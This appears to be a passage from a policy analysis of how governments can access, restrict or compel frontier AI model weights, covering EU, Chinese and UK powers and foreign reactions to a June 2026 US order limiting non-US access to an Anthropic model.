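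Britain does not seem close to passing new AI legislation. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed international principles on human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, which Britain would promote as president of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham indicated that agreement on such principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Such principles could shape a later law, but until Britain passes one, its testers still depend on developers' consent.

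| Power | What triggers it | Known use on a frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply on the EU market | None |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Export from the EU for certain dangerous uses | None |
| China's technology catalogue, as drafted in October 2026 | Transfer abroad, including new open releases | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rule |
| China's filing system | Offering a service to the Chinese public | Over 700 models filed, but as services |
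| UK export law | Transfer out of Britain for certain dangerous uses | None |
| UK investment law | A deal that gives someone control of the asset | None |

### Refusing a model and commanding its weights

A state can keep a foreign model out of its market because it has jurisdiction there. It can fine a local subsidiary, forbid local companies to buy the service or order internet providers to block it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI changed its privacy notices and user controls. A state with a large market can use such pressure to change how a company behaves elsewhere, since developers often prefer to build one product for everyone.

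To get the weights, officials need someone who has the file and must obey them. If the developer's servers, engineers and executives are all in the United States, European officials have nobody they can compel to hand over a copy, and the developer can leave the European market and keep its model. Even a developer that wanted to help might need US permission. If the Commerce Department had sent its June 2026 letter in September, after the EU's powers took effect, Anthropic would have needed a US license to let the Commission's experts in Brussels examine Fable 5, and could have faced an EU fine for refusing them access.

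A foreign government has more leverage when a developer keeps a working copy of its model in that government's territory. If an American lab runs its model in Ireland to serve European customers, the decrypted weights are on Irish soil, and Irish authorities could in principle seize the machines, though the lab could probably delete the weights first. Britain has more leverage than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. But DeepMind's parent company is American, and British control over the staff does not guarantee control over weights stored in another country.

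A state that cannot control a closed model's weights can still obtain an open model's weights, as anyone can, but it cannot easily keep them out of the country. In January 2025 the Italian authority also acted against DeepSeek's app, but Italians could still download R1 and run it themselves.

### Foreign reactions to the June 2026 order

Before the June order, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner program, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*. The order ended their access, and its partial relaxation on June 26 did not restore it. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the order was the first time a government had told a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

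Competitors saw an opportunity in the order. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI lab, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

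Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the timing of the Chinese, Brazilian and Japanese announcements was no coincidence. The order may have influenced the marketing, but it can't explain why the models existed, because a competitive model takes longer than a day or two to train. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but both countries had turned to it before June. These examples are better evidence that demand already existed for models that Washington cannot switch off.

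Allied governments' concern is clearer in a later dispute over access for British testers. Britain's AI minister was referring to that dispute, not the June order, when he warned in October about relying on another country's technology.

It is still hard to tell whether the order did lasting damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote of a loss of trust that would be difficult to repair, but their article appeared on July 1, the day Anthropic restored access, before customers had time to show whether they would come back. Chinese models had been gaining users since late 2024, partly because they were cheap, so their continued growth is also weak evidence of damage from the order. Stronger evidence would be foreign banks or ministries that ended their contracts because of the order, or that began paying to keep a second model ready.

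A government that switches to Qwen also gets less independence than it may expect. It can keep running the version it has downloaded whatever Beijing decides, but only if it has enough chips, and the best chips are mostly subject to American export rules. For newer versions, it depends on Alibaba continuing to publish them, which would require a license from Beijing under the October draft.
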